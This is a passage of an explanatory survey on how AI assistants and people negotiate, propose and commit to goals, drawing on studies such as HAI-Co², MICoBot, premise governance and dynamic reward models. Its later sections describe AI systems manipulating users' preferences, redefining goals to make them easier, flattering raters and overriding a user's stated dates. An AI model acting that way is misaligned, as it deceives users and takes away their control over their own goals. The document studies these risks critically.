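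One rule, that the user prefers a detailed modular design, is doubtful. The system inferred it because the user chose a specification with seven modules over one with five. But the user also cut the seven modules to six, and may simply have wanted the module for analysis and reporting, which the shorter specification lacked. A mistake would carry over into the tournament, because the model judges the diagrams using its own rules and the user sees only the programs made from the two finalists. Dutta and colleagues automated the judging to save the user effort, but note that an expert could do it instead.

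They also asked 14 doctoral students in natural language processing to compare ready-made conversations, one produced with HAI-Co² and one with GPT-4 Turbo alone. Eleven or 12 of them favoured HAI-Co² on each of five questions, including how well the assistant adapted when the user's preferences changed. Dutta and colleagues do not claim that the example is scientifically rigorous, and it leaves out several parts of the framework, including a utility function designed for the task. The students were also judging how well an assistant had served somebody else. In a fair test of objective co-construction, people would work on their own problems, and researchers would then assess whether they had arrived at better goals.

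### When the goal rests on a mistake about the system

An edit or a plan can mislead a system if the person misunderstands what the system will do. The user in the pendulum example might have deleted the utilities module because they expected the system to put those functions elsewhere. *Goal Alignment*, which Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan published in 2024 after a 2023 preprint, centers on such mistaken expectations.

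In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants good tea but hasn't considered that the robot might use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user also suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow this plan, but it can infer from it that the user wants good tea.

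The preprint of *Goal Alignment* uses two models. The robot's model contains the actions it can actually take and their effects, and the human model contains the user's beliefs about the robot. A goal is a set of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the tea is made". The user states a goal Gᴴ but has a fuller goal G\*. The stated goal is *misaligned* if the robot could achieve everything in Gᴴ without achieving everything in G\*.

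If Sᴴ is the set of facts the user expects to be true once the plan is finished, then:

Gᴴ ⊆ G\* ⊆ Sᴴ

The user really wants everything they asked for, and everything they want would be true at the end of the plan as they imagine it. This leaves a limited list of facts to ask about. For the tea, the list includes the quality of the leaves, the position of the ladder and whether the robot used it. Asking "Is that all you want?" would not work, because people leave out things they can't imagine being different. People who ask for tea don't add that it should contain water, but they could easily answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea without it.

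The robot proceeds as follows:

1. If it cannot achieve even the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists.
2. If it can make everything in Sᴴ true, by whatever route, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time, starting with the one whose answer it estimates to be most valuable.
4. After a "yes", it adds the fact to the goal and checks that the goal is still achievable. After a "no", it drops the fact and checks whether it can now achieve all the others.
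5. It stops when it finds a plan that covers everything the user might still want, or when it learns that the user wants something it cannot do.

"Valuable" has a narrower meaning here than it did for preference elicitation. The robot favours questions that help to establish whether the goal is achievable, without considering how much better off the answer would leave the user. It also needs the probability that each fact f belongs to the goal, which it estimates from the length of the user's plan:

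p(f ∈ G\*) ∝ exp(−β × |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|)

C(πᴴ) is the number of steps in the user's plan, C(π_f) is the number in the shortest plan that achieves the stated goal plus f under the human model, and β reflects how rational the user is. Suppose the user's plan takes six steps, the shortest plan for any tea takes three, and the shortest plan for tea from the good leaves takes six. With β = 1, the good leaves have a weight of e⁰ = 1, while a fact that would be true of any cup of tea has a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05. The robot therefore considers the good leaves about 20 times as likely as such a fact to be part of the goal, because wanting them explains why the user bothers with the ladder.

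Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that the procedure always finds a suitable plan if there is one. In the tea example, it asked an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, with a maximum of eight. One question would have been enough, because using the ladder was the only expected fact the robot could not reproduce.

They also ran it on 25 standard planning problems, with randomly altered models standing in for people's mistaken beliefs and a program answering the questions. In 13 problems, the robot asked nothing because it could reproduce everything the user expected, so these problems barely tested the questioning. In the other 12, it asked about 63% of the facts on the list overall. It averaged 29 questions on one problem about a planetary rover, which few real users would tolerate.

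The procedure allows for the user's mistaken belief but does not correct it. Someone who gets good tea this way may still believe that the robot can climb, and suggest the ladder again next time. If the user does want something impossible, the procedure ends there. A robot that negotiated could explain that it cannot climb and offer to use the best leaves within reach. Mechergui and Sreedharan also assume that the robot already knows what the user believes about it, but in practice it would probably have to learn this through conversation.

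### Reflecting on examples

People may find it hard to describe a value such as respect, even to a system they understand well. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system built to help with this. It turns a conversation into a personal *reward model*, a program that judges whether an agent's behaviour matches one person's idea of a value.

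In the first study, the agent picked apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. The system grouped more than 1,000 recordings of the agent's behaviour by similarity and showed the participant a typical one from each group. The participant explained in one to three sentences whether the agent had been respectful. A language model then guessed what the participant was basing the judgements on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as whether it picked up litter or took other agents' apples. The participant replied to the guess and the suggestions, and could explain the first recordings again.

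Next, the system looked for recordings it was unsure about. The language model assigned each one a probability of being respectful, p₁, and of being disrespectful, p₀, and the system calculated its uncertainty as:

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The system asked about the most uncertain recording and added the answer to the conversation. The final reward model is the language model with the whole conversation in its prompt, and it gives new behaviour a reward of 1 or 0. Blair and colleagues did not train an agent with these rewards.

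Twenty-one people from the University of Waterloo took part in the orchard study, and nine others took part in a study of what a self-driving car should do when a fatal accident is unavoidable. After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 new cases. The researchers used 20 to test the reward models and 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison. The main comparison was with a reward model that used the same person's explanations without the reflective part of the conversation.

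| Source of the judgements | Respect in the orchard (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 67% or 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures are the share of test cases judged correctly. Those from the orchard study are adjusted for the unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful cases. In the driving study, the personal networks reached 67% using images and 79% using a list of features.

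The nine-point gain in the orchard study is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13 points. The 12-point gain in the driving study is much less certain, with an interval of 4 to 27 points. Personal models mattered more in the orchard study because people disagreed more about respect. Participants mentioned 12 features of the agent's behaviour, and only one pair relied on the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance in the orchard study, but this approach worked well for the driving dilemmas.

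No participant used a version of the system without reflection. Blair and colleagues made the comparison model by leaving out part of each conversation, so it had less information. How much less is unclear because the two published accounts differ. According to the 2024 paper, the comparison model used only the explanations given before the reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a rewritten account of the same studies, reports that it also used cases chosen for their uncertainty. If the 2024 description is correct, some of the gain could come from the extra explanation rather than the reflection.

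### Discovering a value or helping to form it

The two papers also describe the conversation differently, though they use the same data. In 2024, Blair and colleagues wrote that it supported "value discovery and refinement". In 2025, they wrote that people construct their preferences during it, and they renamed the step in which participants revise their explanations from "preference clarification" to "preference construction".

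The interviews give some support to both descriptions. In the orchard study, several participants began with a simple definition of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and changed it after seeing examples and suggestions. Two said the system's suggestions helped them narrow down what they were considering, and two said the suggestions led them to think about respect in new ways. In the driving study, only one of the nine participants went back to revise their explanations, and another said their rules stayed the same throughout. The full conversation still outperformed the comparison model, which suggests that reflection can help people express a view they already hold.

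The accuracy figures cannot show whether the suggestion uncovered a view participants already held or created a new one, because participants labelled the test cases only after the conversation. Suppose someone starts out caring only about orchard boundaries, hears the suggestion about litter and decides that litter matters too. Their labels will reflect the new definition, so a model that includes their reply about litter will predict those labels better than one built only from their earlier explanations. The result would be the same if they had cared about litter all along and the suggestion had only brought it to mind.

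A better test would also have people label some cases before the conversation, and would randomize which features the system suggests. If people's labels shifted towards the features they heard about, the system would be helping to form the value. This would not show that anything had gone wrong, since a person can rightly conclude that a new consideration matters.

Blair and colleagues' system negotiates in a limited way, because it proposes considerations that the person can accept or reject. But the person approves only a description of respect, which the reward model then applies without further approval. The model is 68% accurate, so a participant would disagree with roughly one in three of its judgements.

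### What joint work costs

Blair and colleagues describe their method as sample-efficient because it needed only four examples per person in the orchard study and six in the driving study, but it looks less efficient in terms of time. In the orchard study, the conversation took 16 minutes on average and gave more accurate results than training on 30 labels, which would have taken about eight minutes, given that participants labelled 50 cases in under 14. In the driving study, the conversation took over 18 minutes and gave less accurate results than networks trained on about seven minutes of labelling. Participants may have labelled faster because the conversation had given them practice, but the comparison still favours simple labelling for questions on which people already have clear views.

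In expert work, much of the effort goes into reviewing. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which programmers became less productive when their role was reduced to checking AI-written code, and they list mental load among the measures that any evaluation of HAI-Co² should include. Editing drafts gives the expert a more active role, but they still have to read two specifications and run two programs in every round.

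The first drafts may also narrow what people consider. Both of the initial specifications in the pendulum example divide the software into modules for physics, graphics and data, so a user who would have been happy with a single short script never sees one. People could anchor on a first draft much as they anchor on the amount to be won when they price a bet, though none of these studies tested for it. The risk may be particularly high with HAI-Co², because each round ends with a single candidate that becomes the basis for the next. Dutta and colleagues suggest that the system explore widely while the expert's preferences are vague and avoid abrupt changes once the requirements have settled. This would help at the beginning, but if the expert realised late on that the whole approach was wrong, the system would already have stopped offering alternatives. Blair and colleagues' method of choosing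 examples that differ from one another is a partial remedy.

The hardest drawback to reduce is the loss of an independent standard, since the assessment again depends on whether the starting goal or the final one is used to judge the result. Switching from the far hotel to the guesthouse lowers the booking's value from 9.2 to 8.0 under the traveller's first set of weights but raises it from 5.2 to 8.0 under the second.

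Hard constraints avoid part of this problem. Even if the user's goals have changed, anyone can check whether the pendulum program runs, or whether total energy stays constant in a simulation without friction. Dutta and colleagues therefore propose judging solutions by the measures used in the relevant field as well as by how well they follow the expert's preferences. But the user can't use those measures to determine whether error logging was a better use of the effort than the modules they deleted to make room for it.

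## Protocols for proposing, contesting and committing to a goal

Dutta and colleagues' framework lets an expert and an AI system revise their aims together, but it doesn't specify how they agree to a revision. Agreeing requires a *protocol*, a set of rules for which moves each side may make and what happens when one refuses or doesn't answer. Suppose the traveller has asked for Monday to Thursday, and the travel assistant finds that the hotel near the venue is cheap for guests who arrive on Sunday. Under one protocol, the assistant could book from Sunday and report the saving. Under another, it would have to ask first. A third would treat the dates as fixed, so the traveller would never hear about the Sunday rate.

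### The moves

A negotiation over a goal has up to seven moves. The table gives a cautious set of rules for them, under which the person has the final say over the goal but the system may decline.

| Move | Who may make it | On silence or deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a gap or conflict | Either | Work that doesn't depend on it continues |
| Say whether it concerns the goal, the facts or the procedure | Either | They treat it as a matter of the goal, so the person decides |
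| Propose a change | Either | The current goal stands |
| Object or make a counter-proposal | Either | The current goal stands, and the system may decline to continue |
| Commit to the goal | The person; the system commits only to helping | Nobody is committed |
| Act | Whoever the agreement names | The system takes only steps it can undo |
| Reopen the goal | Either | The system pauses the steps that the dispute affects |

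Identifying the kind of conflict shows who can settle it. If the traveller and the assistant disagree about whether the near hotel has a room, they can check the booking site. But only the traveller can decide whether a better night's sleep is worth $40.

Researchers have been defining explicit message types for software agents for decades. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, point to languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, which define what it means for an agent to make a request, a commitment or a promise. In one of their examples, someone who wants to avoid a visitor has their agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it can look up the time, because asking the visitor would reveal who wanted to know. A formal language can have one type of request for looking up the time and another for asking the visitor, so the host's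 agent doesn't have to guess which is meant, as it would with an ordinary sentence. Agreement in ordinary language is also ambiguous, since "Sunday sounds nice" could be a commitment or a polite remark.

### When a proposal is worth making

Say the Sunday booking is worth 12 to a traveller who accepts it on reflection, because the room is then both close and cheap. It is worth 0 to one who doesn't, perhaps because they promised to be at home that day. The assistant considers the two cases equally likely. If it simply books from Sunday, the expected utility is 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is less than the 6.8 from taking the original request literally.

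If the assistant proposes the change instead, the traveller can refuse. The assistant can then ask whether price or distance matters more, which is worth 9.6 with a truthful traveller. The expected utility of proposing is therefore:

0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 9.6 = 10.8

This is 1.2 more than asking about price and distance alone, before deducting anything for the extra exchange. The calculation assumes that travellers who care most about price are as likely to accept as those who care most about distance.

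Preference elicitation could produce the same gain of 1.2. An assistant that thought to ask "Could you come on Sunday if that made the near hotel cheap?" would also reach 10.8, because the gain comes from considering a change to the stated dates, whether the assistant proposes the change or asks about it. But an assistant that may propose changes to the goal has a reason to look at other dates, whereas one that takes the stated dates as settled does not.

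The order of the moves also affects the result. If each reply reduces the traveller's utility by 1, asking only about price and distance gives an average utility of 8.6, and asking that first and then proposing Sunday gives 8.8. Proposing Sunday first gives 9.3, because the half of travellers who accept never have to answer the other question. If fewer than about three in ten accepted, proposing Sunday first would be worse than asking only about price and distance.

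Expected utility alone would sometimes favour skipping the proposal. If the assistant were 95% sure that the traveller would accept, booking from Sunday without asking would be worth 11.4, compared with 10.8 for proposing it first. A rule that only the person can commit to a change of goal gives up this 0.6 but protects the one traveller in twenty who would get a useless booking, and more if that 95% is too high.

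The rule matters even more when the traveller doesn't reply. At an acceptance probability of 0.6, booking Sunday has an expected utility of 7.2, against 6.8 for the far hotel, so an assistant that maximised expected utility would override the dates. An assistant that followed the rules in the table would keep to the dates it was given.

### Decision-Oriented Dialogue

Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, reduce this kind of exchange to a small formal model. Each participant has some private information. The assistant might know the prices of flights and hotels, for example, while the user knows what they prefer. They talk in ordinary language except for three formal messages: a proposed decision, an acceptance and a rejection. A rejection clears the proposal, and the dialogue ends when all the other participants accept one. Together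 they try to maximise:

R_θ(W′) − Σₜ C(mₜ)

Here W′ is the decision, R_θ(W′) is its value under the preferences θ, and C(mₜ) is the time or effort that message t takes. The expression applies the value-of-information test to every message, including proposals.

Lin and colleagues built three tasks on this model:

- In *Assignment*, two conference organisers match eight reviewers to eight papers. Each organiser has a 40% chance of seeing any given score for how well a reviewer suits a paper. The program rescales the scores differently for each of them, so they have to compare reviewers instead of reading out numbers. Either can propose a matching.
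- In *Planning*, an assistant helps a user choose three places to visit in a city. Only the assistant can make proposals. The user sees how each one scores, which stands in for a real person's sense of whether they like it.
- In *Mediation*, an assistant arranges flights for two people who can't talk to each other. It can see their flight options and work calendars, but not their personal calendars or how much each meeting matters. Both people have to accept the final proposal.

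Pairs of people produced 409 dialogues, which took a median of just over eight minutes. They reached about 90% of the maximum score in Assignment and Planning and nearly 100% in Mediation. When 13 people worked with GPT-3 as the assistant, in 77 dialogues, the scores were lower and the conversations longer. GPT-3 sometimes got stuck making similar proposals, and the conversations could have been even longer if the researchers hadn't told participants to accept the best proposal they could get. When GPT-3 played both roles, the scores fell further, which suggests that the human partners had been making up for some of its mistakes.

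To find out where GPT-3 went wrong, Lin and colleagues gave it whole conversations between people with only the final proposal missing. It still scored well below humans in Planning, and in Assignment it did no better than a random matching, according to the project page for *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*. So part of the problem was calculation, which the researchers thought software tools could help with.

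Other failures concerned the negotiation itself. GPT-3 asked general questions such as "Do you have any other preferences?", whereas people asked questions that narrowed the choice. It agreed to one plan and then proposed another. In Mediation, it sometimes made a proposal after consulting only one of the travellers. Yet the researchers found no major difference between the types of message used with GPT-3 and those used between people, which suggests that an assistant can use similar types of message to people and still negotiate badly.

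These results come from a 2022 model and are little evidence of how current systems would score. Lin and colleagues released the tasks, but in June 2026 the code page still listed the self-play evaluation as "Coming soon!", so anyone repeating it with a newer model would have had to rebuild it.

As in the standard assistance game, preferences stay fixed, so no message can change what counts as a good decision. Everyone also knows the hard constraints from the start. A Sunday arrival outside the traveller's dates is an invalid proposal if those dates are a hard constraint, but it can be scored like any other option if they are only a preference.

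### Deciding what is worth negotiating

A proposal to change a goal can involve any of the assumptions behind a plan, but most aren't worth discussing. In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026) suggest *premise governance*, which limits negotiation to the assumptions that a decision depends on. A premise here is an explicit claim that helps to justify an action. The approach is intended for decisions in which people dispute the aims, results arrive late and mistakes are hard to reverse. Jain, Khurana and colleagues argue that in those conditions, an assistant that readily agrees with an expert can build unspoken assumptions into its advice, and nobody finds out in time.

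Their system keeps a record of premises outside the language model and marks each one as draft, contested, committed or rejected. When something new conflicts with what the committed premises imply, the system's response depends on the type of premise affected.

| What the conflict is about | Response | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, limits or priorities (*teleological*) | Revise them | The Sunday rate is a reason to reconsider the dates |
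| Causes and expected effects (*epistemic*) | Investigate | The near hotel turns out to be beside a building site, so it may not be restful |
| Standards of evidence, roles or rules for deciding (*procedural*) | Negotiate the rule | A colleague approves the booking, but may not have the authority |

In Jain and colleagues' example, a physics teacher uses an assistant to set practice on Newton's third law, with a target of at least 80% accuracy. A student reaches 85%, so the teacher prepares to move him on. But the student can't explain why the forces are equal and opposite, or apply the idea to swimming. The teacher's goal, an understanding that transfers to new situations, hasn't changed. The conflict is procedural, because the drill scores were the wrong evidence that the student had reached that goal. The assistant marks the premise "drill score implies transfer" as contested and suggests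 having the student teach the idea back. This exercise shows that he can follow the procedure but can't justify it, and the teacher turns to explanation before moving on.

The assistant presents the expert with a *decision slice*, so the expert doesn't have to inspect the whole record. The slice contains the disputed premise, the evidence against it, what would change if it were false, and one or two ways to resolve the dispute. The system blocks a consequential action until every premise the action depends on is committed. The expert can override the block, but the system then logs the risk. The assistant can propose changes and tests, but the expert decides on goals, standards of evidence and final commitments.

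For the hotel booking, "price matters more than distance" would be a load-bearing draft because reversing it would change the hotel, so the assistant would have to settle it before booking. The traveller's taste in hot drinks wouldn't hold up the booking. If the traveller didn't reply, the booking would wait, which is safe while rooms remain but could end with both hotels full. Jain and colleagues allow the assistant to offer a more conservative alternative under a logged risk, which here could be a refundable room.

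As the Sunday rate shows, the system reacts only to conflicts with what it has recorded. If the record includes "the near hotel is expensive", the new rate contradicts it and the assistant has a reason to raise the issue. If the record contains only the dates and the budget, the far hotel satisfies both, and the Sunday rate conflicts with nothing. The blocking rule has the same weakness, because an unrecorded premise can't block a booking. Preference elicitation fails in a similar way when the right preference is missing from its list.

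Jain and colleagues predict that premise governance would help people reach decisions of the same quality faster, reduce misplaced trust and keep people from reopening settled points. They have not tested these predictions. The predicted time saving is the most doubtful, since people would have to spend time approving premises, which an ordinary assistant does not require.

### Rewarding the system for asking

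Another way to encourage these exchanges is to put a reward for them in the system's objective. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, include a component called Interactive & Negotiable Alignment in a broader proposal for handling conflicts of values, disagreements between groups and missing information. When a system can't resolve its uncertainty alone, it may ask for what is missing, negotiate a safer alternative, refuse constructively or pass the case to a person. Its policy π maximises:

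E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + β I(UserIntent; aₜ) ]

The first term is the usual discounted reward. The second is a bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty about the user's intent, and β sets its size.

The bonus would encourage a system that tends to guess to ask questions instead. But like other rewards for information gain, it also rewards questions whose answers can't change the booking, such as whether the traveller drinks tea or coffee. The first term already rewards useful questions, as in an assistance game, so a system that solved the problem well wouldn't need the bonus. Premise governance avoids useless questions by checking whether an answer would change the action.

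Despite its name, the formula also describes elicitation, because it treats the user's intent as hidden and the system's actions as ways to reveal it. Proposing Sunday would earn the bonus for showing whether the traveller is flexible about dates, but nothing for giving them a better idea.

Bao and colleagues' wider proposal usefully limits what can be negotiated. In one example, a hospital's compliance lead wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected data leak. A user's agreement can't waive a patient's privacy, so the system should first enforce privacy and legal constraints, then find out what the person is authorised to see, and only then deal with the competing interests.

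They have not tested the component, but they tested four existing models on 91 prompts written to contain a conflict, a disagreement or an ambiguity. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the problem properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. One prompt asked for a film's "initial exhibition date" when the film had a festival premiere, a cinema run, an online event and a streaming release. Gemini 2.5 Flash entered the date of the online event without asking whether it counted. A language model scored the responses. On a sample of 50, it agreed with human raters 84% of the time overall but only 71% on ambiguous cases, where it tended to pass confident answers that included caveats, which the raters would have failed. The prompts were synthetic and chosen to be difficult, so the figures don't indicate how often models fail in ordinary use.

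### Refusing, bargaining and accepting in part

In Lin and colleagues' model, the other side can only accept or reject a complete proposal. A traveller who liked the near hotel but not the Sunday arrival would have to reject both and explain in conversation which part they objected to. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Doo, Shah and colleagues (2025) suggest a more graded response for clinicians who review AI-generated reports. A radiologist could accept the useful findings in a chest X-ray report, flag the errors and score the severity of each error. The scores might later guide updates to the model. Doo and colleagues outline a proof of concept but present no finalised results. The clinician contests a report, not a goal, so the approach would need extending before someone could use it to accept one part of a proposed goal and reject another.

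Giving a reason with an objection can move the discussion forward. Dignum and Dignum distinguish negotiation, which they consider useful when agents serve competing interests, from argumentation, in which agents with different knowledge look for the best solution together. In their example of argumentation, the parties discuss whether an elderly patient should have surgery, and one mentions a newer, less risky technique. By their definitions, much of goal negotiation is argumentation. They consider current language-model agents weak at argumentation because it requires tracking which claims support or undermine which others.

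*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) describes MICoBot, a household robot that talks with a person about which of them should do each step of a task. Either can make or decline a request. Real people have tested this protocol, though for dividing up work instead of choosing a goal.

The robot estimates how long it and the person would each take over a step, including the time the robot would lose if it failed. It multiplies the person's time by α, which makes human effort count for more, and divides it by p, the estimated probability that the person will agree to help. It then chooses the division of labour with the lowest total. Suppose α is 2, a step takes the person 10 seconds and the robot expects to need 50. If p is 0.8, the person's adjusted time is 25 seconds, so the robot asks for help. If earlier refusals have lowered p to 0.3,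 the adjusted time is about 67 seconds and the robot tries the step itself.

Each request the person makes becomes a constraint on this calculation. If no division of labour satisfies every constraint, the robot drops the most recent one and explains what it can't do. Dropping the latest constraint is reasonable when someone has just asked for something physically impossible. It would often be the wrong choice when the request concerns a goal, since a person's latest request is usually the best guide to what they want now. The experiment had no way to resolve a true deadlock, so the trial ended if someone twice refused a step that the robot couldn't do.

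Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot directed by a language model alone, on one of three tasks.

| | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 78% | 28% |
| Steps completed | 94% | 58% |
| Steps done by the person | 40% | 18% |
| Participants who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

The difference in completed tasks came mostly from assembling a toy car and packing a gift, which the language model alone never finished. It kept assigning the robot steps it couldn't perform. MICoBot had learned from simulation which steps would fail, so the comparison tests this knowledge together with the dialogue. Yu and colleagues' simulations isolate the dialogue better. In them, results were slightly worse when only the robot could start a discussion than when both could, and much worse when only the person could, because the robot couldn't ask for help.

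In one conversation, the robot asks a participant to open a package with scissors. He replies that the robot should fetch the scissors and open the package itself. The robot says it can bring the scissors but not use them, and he agrees to do the cutting if it brings them. Over such dialogues, acceptance of MICoBot's requests for help rose from 55% to 86%. Yu and colleagues describe this as successful persuasion, and offering to fetch the scissors is a fair way to persuade someone. But the acceptance rate could have risen just as much if the robot had worn people down.

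The closest thing to a negotiation over the goal in the MICoBot examples went badly. While packing the gift, a participant said it would be nice if the tissue paper lay flatter, and offered to fix it if the robot held the toy car. This was a new standard for a well-packed gift. The robot replied by asking for help with the lid, and when the participant repeated the request, it moved on to the ribbons. MICoBot works from a fixed plan, so it could not adopt the proposal.

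### Committing to a goal, and reopening it

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose a design pattern called "branch and compare goals", which lets people try out a change of goal before they commit to it. The system keeps working towards the goal that the person or organisation has authorised. Meanwhile, it creates branches with different goals and uses prototypes or simulations to show where each would lead. People compare the results, record their reasons and decide whether to change the goal. They can reject every branch. A new goal takes effect only after the usual decision process approves it and the system checks it against any constraints.

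Their example is a community choosing an energy investment. Residents could see what would follow from prioritizing energy output or land preservation, but saying in conversation that they now cared more about land wouldn't change the selected project. Neither GOOD, which infers goals from conversation, nor Dutta and colleagues' co-constructed utility has a separate adoption step like this.

The assistant could prepare two itineraries, one from Monday with the far hotel and one from Sunday with the near hotel, and book neither until the traveller chose. Seeing the full itineraries might reveal a consequence that the original proposal did not show, such as an extra evening meal to pay for, but they would take longer to read than a one-line question. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that direct elicitation is simpler when goals are stable and well understood, and that immediate changes may suit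 low-stakes choices that people can easily reverse. They also warn that the selection of branches presented can steer people, and recommend describing the alternatives in contrasting ways.

The evidence for the pattern consists of hypothetical cases and existing tools that implement part of it. Google's What-If Tool lets users change the weight given to false positives relative to false negatives in a classifier and compare the results. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, lets developers return to a saved state and continue along a different path. Neither manages approval of a new goal. Zhu and colleagues also note that replaying a path in LangGraph can repeat actions in the outside world, so an assistant that explored two itineraries this way might book a hotel twice.

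A commitment also needs a rule for when either side may reopen it. Dignum and Dignum describe one agent booking a flight while another books a hotel. If there is no flight home on the planned day, the traveller has to stay an extra night, when the preferred hotel may be full. The agents should explain the changes to the user, ask permission, or both. Without such a rule, each agent could make a sensible local adjustment and leave the traveller with a trip they never agreed to. If the rule is too broad, though, the traveller has to approve every change of departure time. Premise governance suggests a reasonable compromise in which the goal is reopened only when a change affects something the person has committed to.

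### What developers prescribe

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that let their models object to a user's instruction but leave the decision to the user. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude can voice concerns if it disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it the user's way. On long tasks, it should look for ways to ask questions without stopping work, or to make its choices clear and reversible. The constitution says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant that notices that an instruction may not serve the user's broader goals should similarly mention the concern briefly and respect the user's final decision.

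These documents are closer to the table of moves than to an assistance game, because the user's decision stands even if the model is confident that the decision is wrong. They are less specific about what the model should do when the user doesn't answer. A reversible choice is a sensible default, but the model has to judge what counts as reversible. For example, a refundable booking from Sunday may be free to cancel but still lead the traveller to buy the wrong train ticket.

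Some products make commitment a separate step. In plan mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code reads the code and writes a plan, and it edits files only after the user approves. This resembles Lin and colleagues' formal proposal and acceptance, with the option to comment and ask for a revision. However, the user approves a list of steps, which may include an easily missed change to the goal. For example, a traveller who skims and approves a ten-step itinerary may not notice that the first step is a hotel check-in on Sunday.

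## When the AI system shapes the goal it is meant to serve

A traveller who approves an itinerary without noticing a mistaken Sunday check-in still has their own preferences, and will object when they find the mistake. The problem is harder to detect if the system has changed what the traveller wants. A system that is allowed to propose goals can steer people towards ones that are easy to reach, make money for its owner, or fit work it has already done. For example, an assistant that has found only a distant hotel could praise the long morning commute until the traveller came to like the idea. The traveller's approval would be sincere, so asking whether they were satisfied would not reveal the problem.

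Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, HAI-Co², carries a considerable risk of the AI system shaping the goal it is meant to serve, because the expert and the system form the objective together. They cite Anthropic's observation that language models may redefine a goal to make it easier when they fail to reach it.

### Rewards that depend on a changeable person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the risk mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that might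 have horrified her when she made the first request.

Their model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, differs from the standard assistance game in letting θ change. Here θ stands for everything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's action aₜ affects both the state of the world and the person, according to the probability

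P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The reward for that step, R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), depends on which θ is used to evaluate it. If one policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, the designer can use that policy. Otherwise the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to choose among the person's past, present and future judgements.

In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later one +100. His scores total zero after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks pursue roughly this objective.

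Even a small gain in score per trip can favour changing the user's preferences if the user keeps using the system for long enough. Suppose a regular traveller wants to be rested and near the venue, and scores the near hotel 9 on every trip. The assistant could book the far hotel once, at a score of 2, and use that trip to persuade the traveller to care only about price. Every later stay at the far hotel would then score 10. Persuasion gives the higher total from the ninth trip onwards, when the totals are 82 and 81. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and the change can't be reversed. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the long-run average reward is higher after it than it could be without it.

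Chat models are usually trained in a way that is closer to judging everything by the person's final preferences, because raters compare replies after reading them. A reply can then be rated higher for flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Under this objective, converting Bob is rewarded in a single step, because only his opinion after the conversion counts.

Judging everything by the starting preferences has two faults, although it looks safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and pull him back if he begins to doubt. The system can also change people in ways they come to dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he now scores every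 step −10.

Planning over a shorter period does not reliably help. It would protect Bob, because the system needs three steps to benefit from converting him. But clickbait gets the best reaction when someone sees it and reduces their trust in the system later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

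| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Can favour making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock them in, or make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still favour influence |
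| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring later steps | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

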